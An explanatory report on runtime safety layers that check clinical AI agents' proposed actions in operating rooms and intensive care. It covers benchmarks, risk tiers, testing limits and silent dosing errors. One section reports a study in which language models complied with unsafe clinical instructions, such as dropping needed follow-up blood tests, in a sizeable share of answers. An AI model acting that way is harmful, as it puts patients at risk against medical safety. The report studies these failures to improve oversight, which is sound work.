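# Runtime safety layers for clinical AI agents in operating rooms and intensive care

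## AI agents in operating rooms and intensive care, and what a runtime safety layer is

A runtime safety layer is software that checks each action an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes before the action takes effect. In a hospital, that system is a clinical AI agent, usually built on a large language model. The agent reads patient data, calls other programs over several steps, and recommends or starts clinical actions such as choosing a drug, setting a dose or changing the care plan. The case for such a check is strong in operating rooms and intensive care units (ICUs), where a wrong dose can injure a patient within minutes. Agents have so far done little clinical work in either setting, and most published designs for safety layers are proposals or prototypes.

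### The two settings

Many of the drugs that keep an anaesthetised or critically ill patient stable are pumped continuously into a vein. Noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, loses most of its effect within minutes of the pump stopping. A nurse or anaesthetist sets a rate, watches the pressure, and adjusts the rate, sometimes for hours. The right rate depends on how the patient responded to the last one, how much blood they have lost since, and what other infusions they are receiving, so no table can give it. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, a comparison on 50 acid–base cases, describes intensive care decisions as trajectory-based rather than static, and lists its reliance on single snapshots as a weakness.

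According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, AI decision support in the ICU typically combines physiological signals over time, laboratory values, drug exposures and structured entries from the electronic record. Bedside clinicians also consider how the patient looks and what the last shift mentioned at handover, but an anaesthetised patient cannot tell them that something feels wrong. They often have to act before they have all of this information.

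Clinicians make mistakes under these conditions too. Yin (2026) cites earlier studies in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* that put the diagnostic error rate in ICUs as high as 23%, more than twice that of general wards. Such errors are much of the reason that software able to read a whole record in seconds is appealing. But Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* that the features that make an ICU attractive for language models also amplify the risks when the models are wrong.

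### Language models, agents and their errors

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, using statistical associations learned from very large collections of text. It does not verify that its output is true, and its only information about the patient is the data it receives.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: work in steps or loops where an intermediate result affects the next step, call outside tools or databases as the task requires, keep track of the task in memory, or divide the work among several modules. By this definition, a program that looks up today's potassium result, runs a dosing calculator and then revises its plan is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one medical question is not. The review *Clinical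 AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) treats memory as optional and describes human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use rather than a capability of the agent, so someone has to build it in.

*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) warns that an agent can carry an error through a chain of dependent actions before anyone intervenes, whereas a standalone model may produce a single flawed answer. *From Data to Decisions* (Kim, Lui and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal for anaesthesia in which this could happen, although the paper presents it as an example of the benefits of agents. One agent reviews a patient's reported penicillin allergy before surgery, judges it low-risk and recommends the antibiotic cefazolin with a test dose. A second agent, in the operating room, receives that judgement, guides the administration of the drug and watches for a reaction. If the first agent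 has misread the allergy history, the second starts with a mistaken judgement of the risk.

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or supported by neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge. For example, a summary might state that a patient took penicillin safely last year when the record has no such entry. An omission is a needed test, treatment, warning or fact that the model leaves out. A plan for pain relief after surgery can be correct in every line and still not mention that the patient's kidneys are failing. Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations because the reader has no statement to check and must already know what should be there.

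### Three degrees of authority

How much harm an error can do depends partly on what the hospital lets the software do with its conclusions.

A clinical AI agent may only give advice. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. The assistant answers clinicians' questions from patient data, hospital documents and medical literature, and the clinicians decide what to do with the answers. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all departments. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documents.

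Software with more authority prepares an order and leaves it for a clinician to sign. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gives "teeing up an order" as an example of an action that sets agents apart from other AI. In an ICU, this could be a new noradrenaline rate, already filled in, that the clinician approves with one click. The signature keeps a clinician formally in charge, but it protects the patient only if the clinician reads the order as carefully as one they had written themselves. Outside intensive care, a pilot in Utah has gone further. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a chatbot with agentic abilities renews prescriptions there, and that physician associations have opposed the removal of human oversight.

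The software with the most authority controls a device directly. The clearest example tested in patients predates today's language models. Kim and colleagues describe a 2016 pilot study of McSleepy, a robot that delivers intravenous anaesthesia, in 20 patients having heart surgery with a bypass machine. McSleepy monitored an index of how deeply the patient was unconscious, an index of the body's response to pain, and a count of muscle twitches that shows how well a muscle relaxant is working. It used these to adjust the infusion rates in real time without clinician input. In 16 of the 20 patients, nobody had to override it. Although McSleepy had wide authority, its task was narrow, because it only used a few measured signals to set a few pump rates. An agent built on a language model reads free text and can propose almost anything, so it is much harder for engineers to set limits on its behaviour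 in advance.

### What hospitals use in late 2026

Most AI agents in hospitals do administrative work. Executives interviewed for Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* described agents that sort IT tickets, answer staff questions and reschedule appointments. They were far more cautious about clinical uses. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston-area system, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and an executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago described high-stakes clinical work as "in the first inning".

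Ardic's review, published in November 2026, similarly finds mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine care. The evidence map by Xu and colleagues grades agents E0 for no peer-reviewed evaluation, E1 for early bench or feasibility work, E2 for prospective studies of clinical impact, and E3 for trials or comparable designs that show outcomes relevant to patients. Of the 29 agents in its table, 20 are graded E0 and nine E1.

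The word "deployed" therefore needs qualifying, especially in the ICU. The most prominent named case there is Qiyuan, a critical-care language model that the Shenzhen device maker Mindray built with the technology company Tencent. It launched in December 2024 and can answer questions about a patient's illness, generate suggestions, write records and look up critical-care knowledge, according to Zhang (2024), *Mindray unveils revolutionary AI model for health care*. Some hospitals had begun to receive it by September 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Tencent's Medical AI Models Break Into Critical Care*. Mindray's own *Responsible AI* page lists the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University among those whose ICUs have it.

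Claims about the operating room are bolder and have less support. In a January statement on its growth strategy, Mindray (2026) announced that it had extended Qiyuan to perioperative care, the care of patients before, during and after surgery. In the same statement, Mindray said the model had cut the length of liver transplant operations by about half at the East Campus of Shanghai's Renji Hospital, but it cited no study for the figure and did not explain how a language model could have this effect.

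Qiyuan is deployed in working ICUs, where clinicians can consult it. Its documented functions are advice and paperwork, which is the lowest degree of authority, and its adoption is not evidence that the advice is good. In Yin's study, version 3.0.1 was run on the records of 184 emergency-ICU patients, and its first-choice diagnosis was correct for 64.1% of them. The study concluded that this was too low for Qiyuan to serve as an independent diagnostic standard.

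Other projects are close to these settings but not in them. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent named Sofiya phones patients before stenting procedures in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory to give instructions and answer questions. The laboratory's director told Scientific American that Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a Mount Sinai nurse testified to the city council that nurses still have to check its work. ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) reported in November that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had started a programme to investigate how agentic AI can fit safely into hospital workflows.

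The more ambitious uses remain research. SUFIA, a prototype that turns a surgeon's spoken commands into plans for a surgical robot, lifted a needle every time in preliminary physical trials but handed it over in only half the attempts. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the physicians of one ICU in judging whether patients were ready to leave. The linked anaesthesia agents of Kim and colleagues are still a proposal. The record of earlier kinds of machine learning suggests that few such projects may reach patients. Moffett and Weissman (2026), in *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, count hundreds of published models for decision support in critical care. Only a handful came into use at the bedside, and fewer still went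 through rigorous trials.

### Which tasks carry the most risk

Devanand and colleagues, six Australian specialists in intensive care, digital health and related fields, sorted ICU uses of language models into three tiers. The tiers are based on how much harm a wrong output could do, whether the resulting decision could be reversed, and how much independent clinical judgement it takes to act on the output safely.

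| Tier | Typical tasks | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting discharge summaries and handover notes, teaching material | A clinician reviews the text before use |
| 2 | Summarising guidelines, preparing ward rounds, generating checklists | A clinician verifies the output against the record or an authoritative source; the output informs but does not direct care |
| 3 | Drug dosing, ventilator adjustment, haemodynamic titration, triage, prognosis | Governed research or controlled pilots only, with formal institutional oversight |

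Haemodynamic titration means adjusting drugs and fluids to hold blood pressure and blood flow where the clinician wants them, so the minute-by-minute work in operating rooms and intensive care falls in Tier 3. The tier depends on the clinical consequence, not on how sophisticated the model is or how much authority it has. Software that only suggests a noradrenaline rate is doing a Tier 3 task, even if a clinician makes every change to the pump by hand.

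The framework also covers "tier creep", a hazard that no formal approval process would catch. For example, a clinician asks a model to tidy a handover note, then to comment on the patient, and then starts using the comments to plan treatment without noticing that the task has changed. Devanand and colleagues judge that informal use of language models in ICUs is already common enough to make this a practical worry.

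The tiers are expert opinion. The group reached them by consensus from literature published up to January 2025, has not tested them prospectively, and calls them hypothesis-generating. Still, the group's reasoning about dosing is hard to fault while there are no prospective ICU trials. The group leaves open how a hospital running a Tier 3 pilot should catch a bad recommendation when it appears, since formal oversight and clear accountability do not by themselves stop an infusion.

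### What a runtime safety layer adds

Scientific American describes a case in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, that shows when such a layer would act. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol then required immediate intravenous fluids. Her nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that fluid her kidneys could not clear might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without the extra fluid. The account is Hart's, as the hospital would not comment. The software was a predictive alert system, not an agent, but an agent following the same protocol could also have drafted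 the fluid order.

Hospitals and developers have other defences against such errors, which work at different times. Training changes the model itself. Adding more dialysis patients to its examples, for instance, would make it err less often across all such patients but would not guarantee that it gets this one right. Testing before use measures the finished model's error rate on a set of cases, and the hospital uses that rate to decide whether to adopt it. Periodic monitoring checks weeks or months of use for signs that performance has shifted. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite the sepsis model of the record-system company Epic, whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. Such a change shows up in the totals after staff have already responded to the individual alerts. Monitoring also cannot rely on user complaints, since feedback on the assistant in Yuksel's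 hospital declined once it became routine.

A runtime safety layer checks an individual proposal, such as giving a woman fluids, against her record and current condition before anyone opens the drip. It can also check the actions the agent takes along the way and the data it receives, including whether a potassium result is from today and belongs to the right patient. In this report, "supervisor" means the software that decides whether a recommendation may proceed, not a senior clinician. A runtime safety layer does not replace training, testing or monitoring, and a supervisor that contains its own model needs all three as well.

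Like the agent it checks, a supervisor can use only the data it receives. Hart knew about the kidneys because he looked at the patient. A supervisor could have detected the problem only if someone had entered the dialysis in the record or another data feed had revealed it. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data that a clinician has, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

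## What testing a model before use can and cannot show

A hospital would have little need for a runtime safety layer if it could show beforehand that an agent almost never makes a dangerous recommendation. Tests of medical language models have become much more realistic since 2023, and the best models now do better than physicians on some of them. But even the best models still make serious errors on these tests, and a model with a perfect score could still make more errors in use than most people expect.

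### From written cases to patient records

In autumn 2023, Chase, Most and colleagues ran an early evaluation of how language models manage ICU drug regimens (*Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, 2025). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2 seven written cases and asked for an updated medication list for each case. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model had produced it. The pharmacists found a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's lists and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude-2's. In one case of raised pressure in the skull, a model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated saline, when the typical dose is 30 mL.

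The pharmacists did not always agree on what was life-threatening. All eight of their warnings about GPT-4 concerned the same three cases, but the other 13 reviews of those cases raised no such warning. All four models are now obsolete, so their error rates don't show how often current models make mistakes, but agreeing on the right answer is still difficult.

In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues tested models against labels that physicians made with hindsight. They divided the records of 94 ICU patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, into 30-minute windows. In each of 930 windows, a model had to assess the patient's status, name the acute problems, recommend actions and identify "red flag" actions that would be unsafe for that patient. Earlier ICU tests had generally treated whatever the original clinicians did as correct, although those clinicians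 had incomplete information and may have chosen badly. For RealICU, five senior ICU physicians read the record of each patient's whole stay, including what happened after each window, and agreed on the labels. These labels are fairer to a model that has good reason to disagree with the original team, but they can also hold it to a standard that nobody at the bedside could have met.

The main result is a trade-off between finding the right actions and avoiding unsafe ones. When GPT-5.4 read the full record, its top five suggestions covered 30.0% of the actions that the physicians recommended, and its rate of unsafe recommendations was 29.8%. When Shen and colleagues added ICU-Evo, a memory system that stores trends, critical events and hypotheses about the patient separately, coverage rose to 53.4%, but the unsafe rate also rose, to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. The trade-off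 did not appear in every model, however. With ICU-Evo, coverage for the open model Qwen3-235B rose from 22.2% to 35.7% while its unsafe rate stayed at 11.7%.

These figures depend heavily on the answer key. Shen and colleagues also built a larger set of 11,862 windows, labeled by a language model that physicians had validated. On that set, GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo had an unsafe rate of 9.0%. Differences in the sample or counting method may explain part of the gap, but it is too wide for a hospital to treat either number as the model's true rate of unsafe advice.

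### Decisions during anaesthesia

*AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a comparable test for the operating room, built from public records of surgery and anaesthesia and run on more than 30 models, including some of the newest. In one part, the model reads a description of a patient at a single moment and makes a decision, and there are 493 such moments. Another part follows 124 operations through 517 decision points. Here the model works as an agent that can request patient data, look up medical knowledge and consult its memory of the case. After each answer, it sees what the real team did and what happened next. The record does not change in response to the model's proposals, so the test cannot show how they would have affected the patient.

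Huang and colleagues trained a separate model on anaesthesiologists' judgements to grade the answers. This grader counts unsafe actions, consequential omissions and inappropriate delays as safety errors. The table shows the share of graded answers with a major or critical error, and the time within which 95% of the multi-step responses arrived.

| Model | Serious errors, single decision | Serious errors, multi-step | Response time, multi-step |
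|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 17.5% | 74.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8% | 19.2% | 14.4 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.4% | 24.3% | 69.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 38.5% | 101.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.7% | 61.9% | 27.2 s |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest error rate in both parts, but its rate was about five times higher when it had to follow a case than when it made a single decision. The percentages are per decision, so the larger number of decisions in a longer case does not explain the increase. To follow a case, the agent had to work out what information it lacked and revise its plan as the patient changed. The mix of questions may also explain some of the difference, because the single-decision figure includes plans for reassessing the patient, on which GPT-6 Astra did especially well, while the multi-step figure covers only decisions about interventions.

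Speed is a separate problem. An anaesthesiologist working with the team set 30 seconds as the longest acceptable wait, and GPT-6 Astra took much longer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was well within the limit, and its error rate was only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Qwen3.5-9B also met the limit and is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, but it made a serious error in more than half of its multi-step decisions.

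### Comparisons with physicians

A hospital also needs to know how a model compares with the physicians it would assist. The best evidence comes from outside intensive care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked a specialist for advice. Across these cases, it lists 4,249 possible tests, drugs and other actions, and specialists rated how much each would help or harm the patient. A model could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

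The worst of the 31 models made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in 8.7%. Giving no treatment was more dangerous than following any of them, since a hypothetical adviser that only offered reassurance would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases. Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the cases to ten board-certified internal medicine physicians, who could use their normal references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, while the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models.

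Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. The design of the test explains some of this, because omissions would have made up 63.9% of the severe errors even for a program that picked actions at random. The result still matters for a runtime safety layer, because when a model fails to order a blood test, there is no order for the layer to stop.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether a model's general ability predicts its safety. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in safety between models that each benchmark accounts for, which is only about two-fifths. Scores on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, had no significant correlation with safety. A hospital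 therefore cannot choose a safe model from general benchmark rankings alone.

Models also did better in other comparisons on written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes in Kenya*, models outscored clinicians on most measures, and some of the largest differences were in safety. But the models wrote much longer answers, which gave them more room to mention the right thing.

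Results from patient care are less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, found no evidence that a language-model assistant changed the prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, but its wide confidence intervals do not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports that evaluators found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of a model's responses and major safety concerns in 2.5%. Both studies concern primary care. The ICU and anaesthesia tests use written cases or old records, so no patient received a treatment that the model proposed.

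### Unsafe instructions and repeated runs

A model may know the right treatment and still go along with a request for the wrong one. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, measured how often this happens. A typical case includes a plan to repeat a patient's blood tests within a week of discharge, followed by an instruction to reduce workload by not arranging them. The model chooses among four actions, two of which are unsafe. Some versions add pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else will take responsibility. Some also include a short reminder to verify or escalate any request that conflicts with patient safety.

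The study tested 20 models on 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 invented scenarios and 100 were adapted from real discharge recommendations. Each model answered each case 840 times across different wordings, reminders and repetitions, giving about 10.1 million answers in total. Harmful answers made up 16.6% of the total without a reminder and 10.1% with one. Pressure had a much smaller effect than the reminder. Without a reminder, 16.0% of answers were harmful when a superior gave the order, compared with 14.3% when the same request came with no added pressure.

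*Communications Medicine* published the study on 26 September 2026. According to Market Business News, the published version also reports how consistent the models were when given the same prompt ten times. All ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups of ten. In some of the other groups, some answers were safe and others were harmful.

This variation makes a single test run unreliable. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in ten. A test that asks the question once will miss the problem 90% of the time. Asking it ten times is better, but if the runs are independent, all ten answers will still be safe about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Even if all ten answers agree, they may all be harmful.

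### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose that a hospital tests an agent on 1,000 cases and finds no serious errors. The true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

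Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 cases, it gives an upper bound of about 3 serious errors per 1,000 recommendations.

In a 20-bed ICU, an agent that makes 15 recommendations per bed per day would make 300 a day. At the upper limit of 3 serious errors per 1,000 recommendations, an agent with a perfect test result could still make almost one serious error a day, or about 330 a year. The true number could be lower, or even zero. To bring the limit down to one serious error a month, the hospital would need about 27,000 test cases without a single error.

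The tests described above are far smaller. A perfect score on NOHARM's 100 cases would leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. RealICU has 930 half-hour windows, but they come from only 94 patients, and windows from the same stay are not independent. If each patient counts as one case, a perfect score would again leave a bound of about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they miss half, a test in which they find none gives an upper bound of about 6 per 1,000, or 1.8 a day in the same unit. This is a practical concern with automated graders. In AnesTRACE, the grader's safety ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of anaesthesiologists in the multi-step part, but at only 0.51 for single decisions.

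Average scores can hide rare errors that graders find. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records for Patients With Acute Poisoning*, average harm scores were low for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians. But of the 256 records from each, reviewers gave high harm scores to 8 of DeepSeek's, 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the physicians'. One kind of serious error was lowering the level of nursing care for a critically ill patient. The study reports a statistically significant difference between the groups, but a standard chi-squared test on these three counts alone gives *p* ≈ 0.16, which is not significant. With so few high harm scores, 256 records per group are too few to rank the three reliably.

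### Differences between the test and the ward

The rule of three also assumes that the hospital uses the same agent that was tested, and on the same kinds of patients, but neither assumption is likely to hold for long.

A safety score applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Developers replace models quickly. The best performers in NOHARM, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models had already replaced them in AnesTRACE. When a vendor updates the model behind an agent, the hospital's existing score is for software it no longer runs. Changing the prompt can also change the score. In the Mount Sinai study, adding a reminder of one or two sentences cut harmful answers on the discharge cases from 46.6% to 24.5%. Yet most safety benchmarks test a single base model in a single mode of deployment, according to *Deployment protocol and base model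 jointly determine residual risk in rule-based clinical LLM supervision*.

Results depend heavily on the cases used. Without a reminder, the rate was 46.6% on the discharge cases but only 10.6% on the invented scenarios. Omar and colleagues suggest that real clinical text makes an unsafe request look more legitimate, whereas invented cases tend to make the unsafe option obvious. The discharge cases also tested a narrower type of request, which could account for part of the gap. Either way, a hospital that had tested its model only on the invented scenarios would have greatly underestimated the rate on the discharge cases. Even tests on real records may not reflect conditions at a particular hospital. RealICU and the Mount Sinai discharge cases both draw on MIMIC-IV, and an ICU elsewhere may have different patients, drug concentrations and styles of note-writing.

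Some errors arise only when the model is connected to other software. The same article on rule-based supervision cites an experiment in which six models made 1.2 million calls to electronic health record tools and often failed to detect mismatched patient identities. A test that supplies the correct record in the prompt cannot reveal this weakness.

AnesTRACE shows how much these connections matter. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B measurements as text instead of images of waveforms and trends, its rate of serious errors on single decisions fell from 42.7% to 27.7% on the same cases. When they stopped Qwen3.5-27B from requesting patient data, its serious error rate in multi-step cases rose from 32.5% to 54.3%. An agent that loses its link to the laboratory system could be in a similar position, but the score the hospital has on file was measured with the link working.

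### The case for better testing

Many of these weaknesses are reasons to test more and to test differently, and the timing of tests is the easiest thing to improve. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared on 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). It found that the tool may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, a problem testers could have looked for before the launch. The researchers who ran the reminder study proposed that developers and hospitals automate safety tests, run them before an AI system enters clinical work, and repeat them after every model update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*.

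A permanent, independent evaluator for medical AI could keep a large collection of cases from many hospitals, hold some back so that developers cannot train on them, and rerun the tests whenever a model changes. It could also collect cases of rare emergencies that a single hospital sees once in several years. NOHARM's public leaderboard, which accepts new models, is a modest version of this idea. The evaluator could also test complete agents, with their prompts and tools, and run each case many times.

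The main obstacle is the number of expert ratings required. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 for 100 cases. At the same rate, the 27,000 cases in the earlier calculation would need about 3.4 million. For a test of that size, an evaluator would have to use automated graders for most of the work and have physicians check samples. The evaluator would then need to measure how many serious errors the graders miss, because that number limits what a test that finds no serious errors can prove. Each hospital would still have to test its own data connections.

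Even at its present scale, testing lets a hospital reject a poor model before any patient is exposed to it, which a runtime safety layer cannot do. Testers can also create dangerous situations, such as an order from a senior doctor to skip a safety check, and repeat them until they have a usable error rate. A runtime layer operates in such situations only when they arise during care. It also records only the errors it catches, so a hospital cannot tell from its log how many it missed.

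Testing can also use hindsight. The physicians behind RealICU knew how each patient's stay had ended when they judged what should have happened earlier. With this hindsight, Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to keep an early interpretation of a patient after later evidence contradicted it. A check on a single order may not detect this fault, because each order can look reasonable under the agent's outdated interpretation.

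## Errors that set off no alarm, and how often clinicians catch them

An agent that does well in testing will still make some dangerous recommendations in use, and these can harm patients unless a person or system catches them in time. Alarms in operating rooms and ICUs respond to broken equipment and abnormal measurements, so spotting bad advice is mostly left to the clinician who reads it. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch most extreme errors when they have time to think, but that plausible errors mislead even physicians trained to use AI.

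### A dose that looks right

In an invented but realistic case, an 80-year-old woman in an ICU has a blood clot in a leg vein. She weighs 48 kg, and her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, is 1.6 mg/dL. A clinical AI agent reads her record and recommends 50 mg of enoxaparin, injected under the skin every 12 hours. This anticoagulant stops a clot from growing but makes bleeding more likely.

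The US prescribing information for enoxaparin gives the usual treatment dose as 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. For this woman that comes to 48 mg, so 50 mg is sensible rounding. But the label reduces the dose to 1 mg per kilogram once a day for patients whose creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, is below 30 mL per minute. Hers is about 21, so the agent's recommendation would give her twice the daily amount on the label for her kidney function.

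A busy doctor could easily sign this order. Enoxaparin is a standard drug for a clot, 50 mg is an ordinary dose, and the weight calculation is correct. A creatinine of 1.6 is only moderately high and would be less worrying in a younger, heavier patient. Because her kidneys clear the drug slowly, it builds up over repeated injections, and she may not bleed until several days later. By then the staff may blame a stomach ulcer or a recent procedure and never check the dose.

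This is a silent error, meaning a wrong recommendation that triggers no technical fault, device alarm or drug alert when the agent makes it. An alarmed failure is one that an existing detector flags. If the agent had crashed while reading the woman's record, the doctor would have seen an error message and worked out the dose without the agent. That would have taken some time, but the doctor would not have been misled by a wrong recommendation.

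Some wrong recommendations quickly cause a problem that sets off an alarm. Suppose the agent proposes a noradrenaline rate ten times too high and a nurse sets the pump to it. The patient's blood pressure climbs within minutes, the monitor sounds an alarm, and the nurse turns the rate down. The surge can still do harm, but the cause is obvious and the drug soon wears off. Enoxaparin, by contrast, acts for many hours after each injection, and protamine, the usual antidote, reverses it only partly.

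### What existing detectors measure

Software monitoring checks whether a program is running, responds in time and returns data in the right format. The enoxaparin recommendation would pass all these checks. Sensor alarms alert staff when a measurement is missing because an electrode has fallen off or a pressure line has come loose, but they don't detect when the agent misinterprets a measurement it has received.

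An infusion pump measures the pressure in its tubing and sounds an alarm when rising pressure suggests a blockage (occlusion). Many pumps also compare the programmed rate with limits for the drug, which might stop the tenfold noradrenaline error before the infusion starts. But these limits generally depend on the drug and the type of ward, so they may allow a rate that is wrong for a particular patient. Enoxaparin comes in a syringe, so the pump is not involved in this case.

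Vital-sign alarms sound when heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level leaves a set range. They can reveal a bad drug decision only after the drug has affected the patient, and they don't identify the cause. If the woman bled heavily, the monitor would eventually show a fast pulse and falling pressure, as it would for many other problems.

Drug alerts come closest to judging the recommendation itself. When a clinician enters an order, the record system compares it with the patient's listed allergies and other drugs, and some systems also check kidney function. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a 2026 proposal by Zheng, Chua and colleagues for software to constrain clinical agents, includes a rule against giving the standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear to a patient with an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) below 30. eGFR, the measure of kidney function that laboratories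 usually report alongside creatinine, is calculated differently from creatinine clearance. This patient's eGFR would be about 32 by the current standard equation, so the rule would let the order through.

Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians override about 90% of generic alerts, so an alert may have little effect even when it fires. They also cite a 2024 trial in which alerts tailored to individual ICU patients reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. A well-designed alert can therefore prevent some silent errors, but it only compares an order with a few chosen fields in the record. It does not test whether the agent's account of the patient is true or whether the plan as a whole makes sense.

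The table shows where several errors would first come to light in a typical ICU.

| Error | First detector likely to respond | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crashes or stops answering | Software monitoring | Within seconds or minutes |
| Agent loses the blood pressure signal because a sensor comes loose | Sensor alarm | Within seconds |
| Infusion line kinks | Pump occlusion alarm | Within minutes, or later at a slow rate |
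| Agent proposes a drug on the patient's allergy list | Drug alert | At order entry |
| Agent proposes ten times the right noradrenaline rate | Pump dose limit, if the hospital has set one; otherwise the blood pressure alarm | When the nurse programs the pump, or minutes after the infusion starts |
| Agent proposes enoxaparin every 12 hours for the woman with poor kidneys | A kidney-function alert, if it uses creatinine clearance; otherwise a blood count or vital-sign alarm after she bleeds | At order entry, or days later |
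| Agent invents a normal kidney result | None | Perhaps never |
| Agent follows an outdated guideline | Usually none until the patient is injured | Days later, or never |
| Agent leaves out a needed test | Usually none | Perhaps never |

### Invented facts, wrong doses, stale guidance and omissions

The last four rows of the table describe different kinds of silent error, and a person or program would have to look in different places to find them.

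An invented fact can mislead a clinician before anyone writes an order. If the agent's summary gave the woman's creatinine as 0.9, the 12-hourly dose would look correct to a doctor who knew the label by heart, and the doctor would have to open the laboratory results to find the mistake. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which tested older models on Irish ICU records, found four hallucinations, all in GPT-4's summaries. One summary said that noradrenaline and vasopressin, which also raises blood pressure, were to stop after the patient left the ICU. The evaluators considered all four of minor clinical significance. ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none, but their summaries were less complete and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

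Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 91.8% of the clinicians surveyed had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Clinicians could report only the hallucinations they had recognised.

An agent can recommend a wrong dose without making a false statement. It could correctly list the woman's age, weight and creatinine, quote the right standard dose, and still recommend too much. In *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI*, a review that has not been peer reviewed, Revesai and Mushiri (2026) use the term "contextual hallucination" for output that is accurate in general but wrong for the patient. Checking each of the agent's sentences against the record would not expose such an error. Someone has to combine the patient's values, work out the kidney function and compare the result with the label.

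Outdated guidance was correct when it was written. For years, intensivists gave starch solutions to restore blood volume in patients with sepsis. Large trials published in 2012 found that patients given starch were more likely to need dialysis, and guidelines turned against it. An agent trained mainly on older texts might still recommend starch and cite a genuine guideline in support. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven categories and puts false and outdated facts in the same one. But a search that finds no support for an invented guideline may well find an outdated one, so the checker also needs to know the guideline's date and whether a newer version has replaced it.

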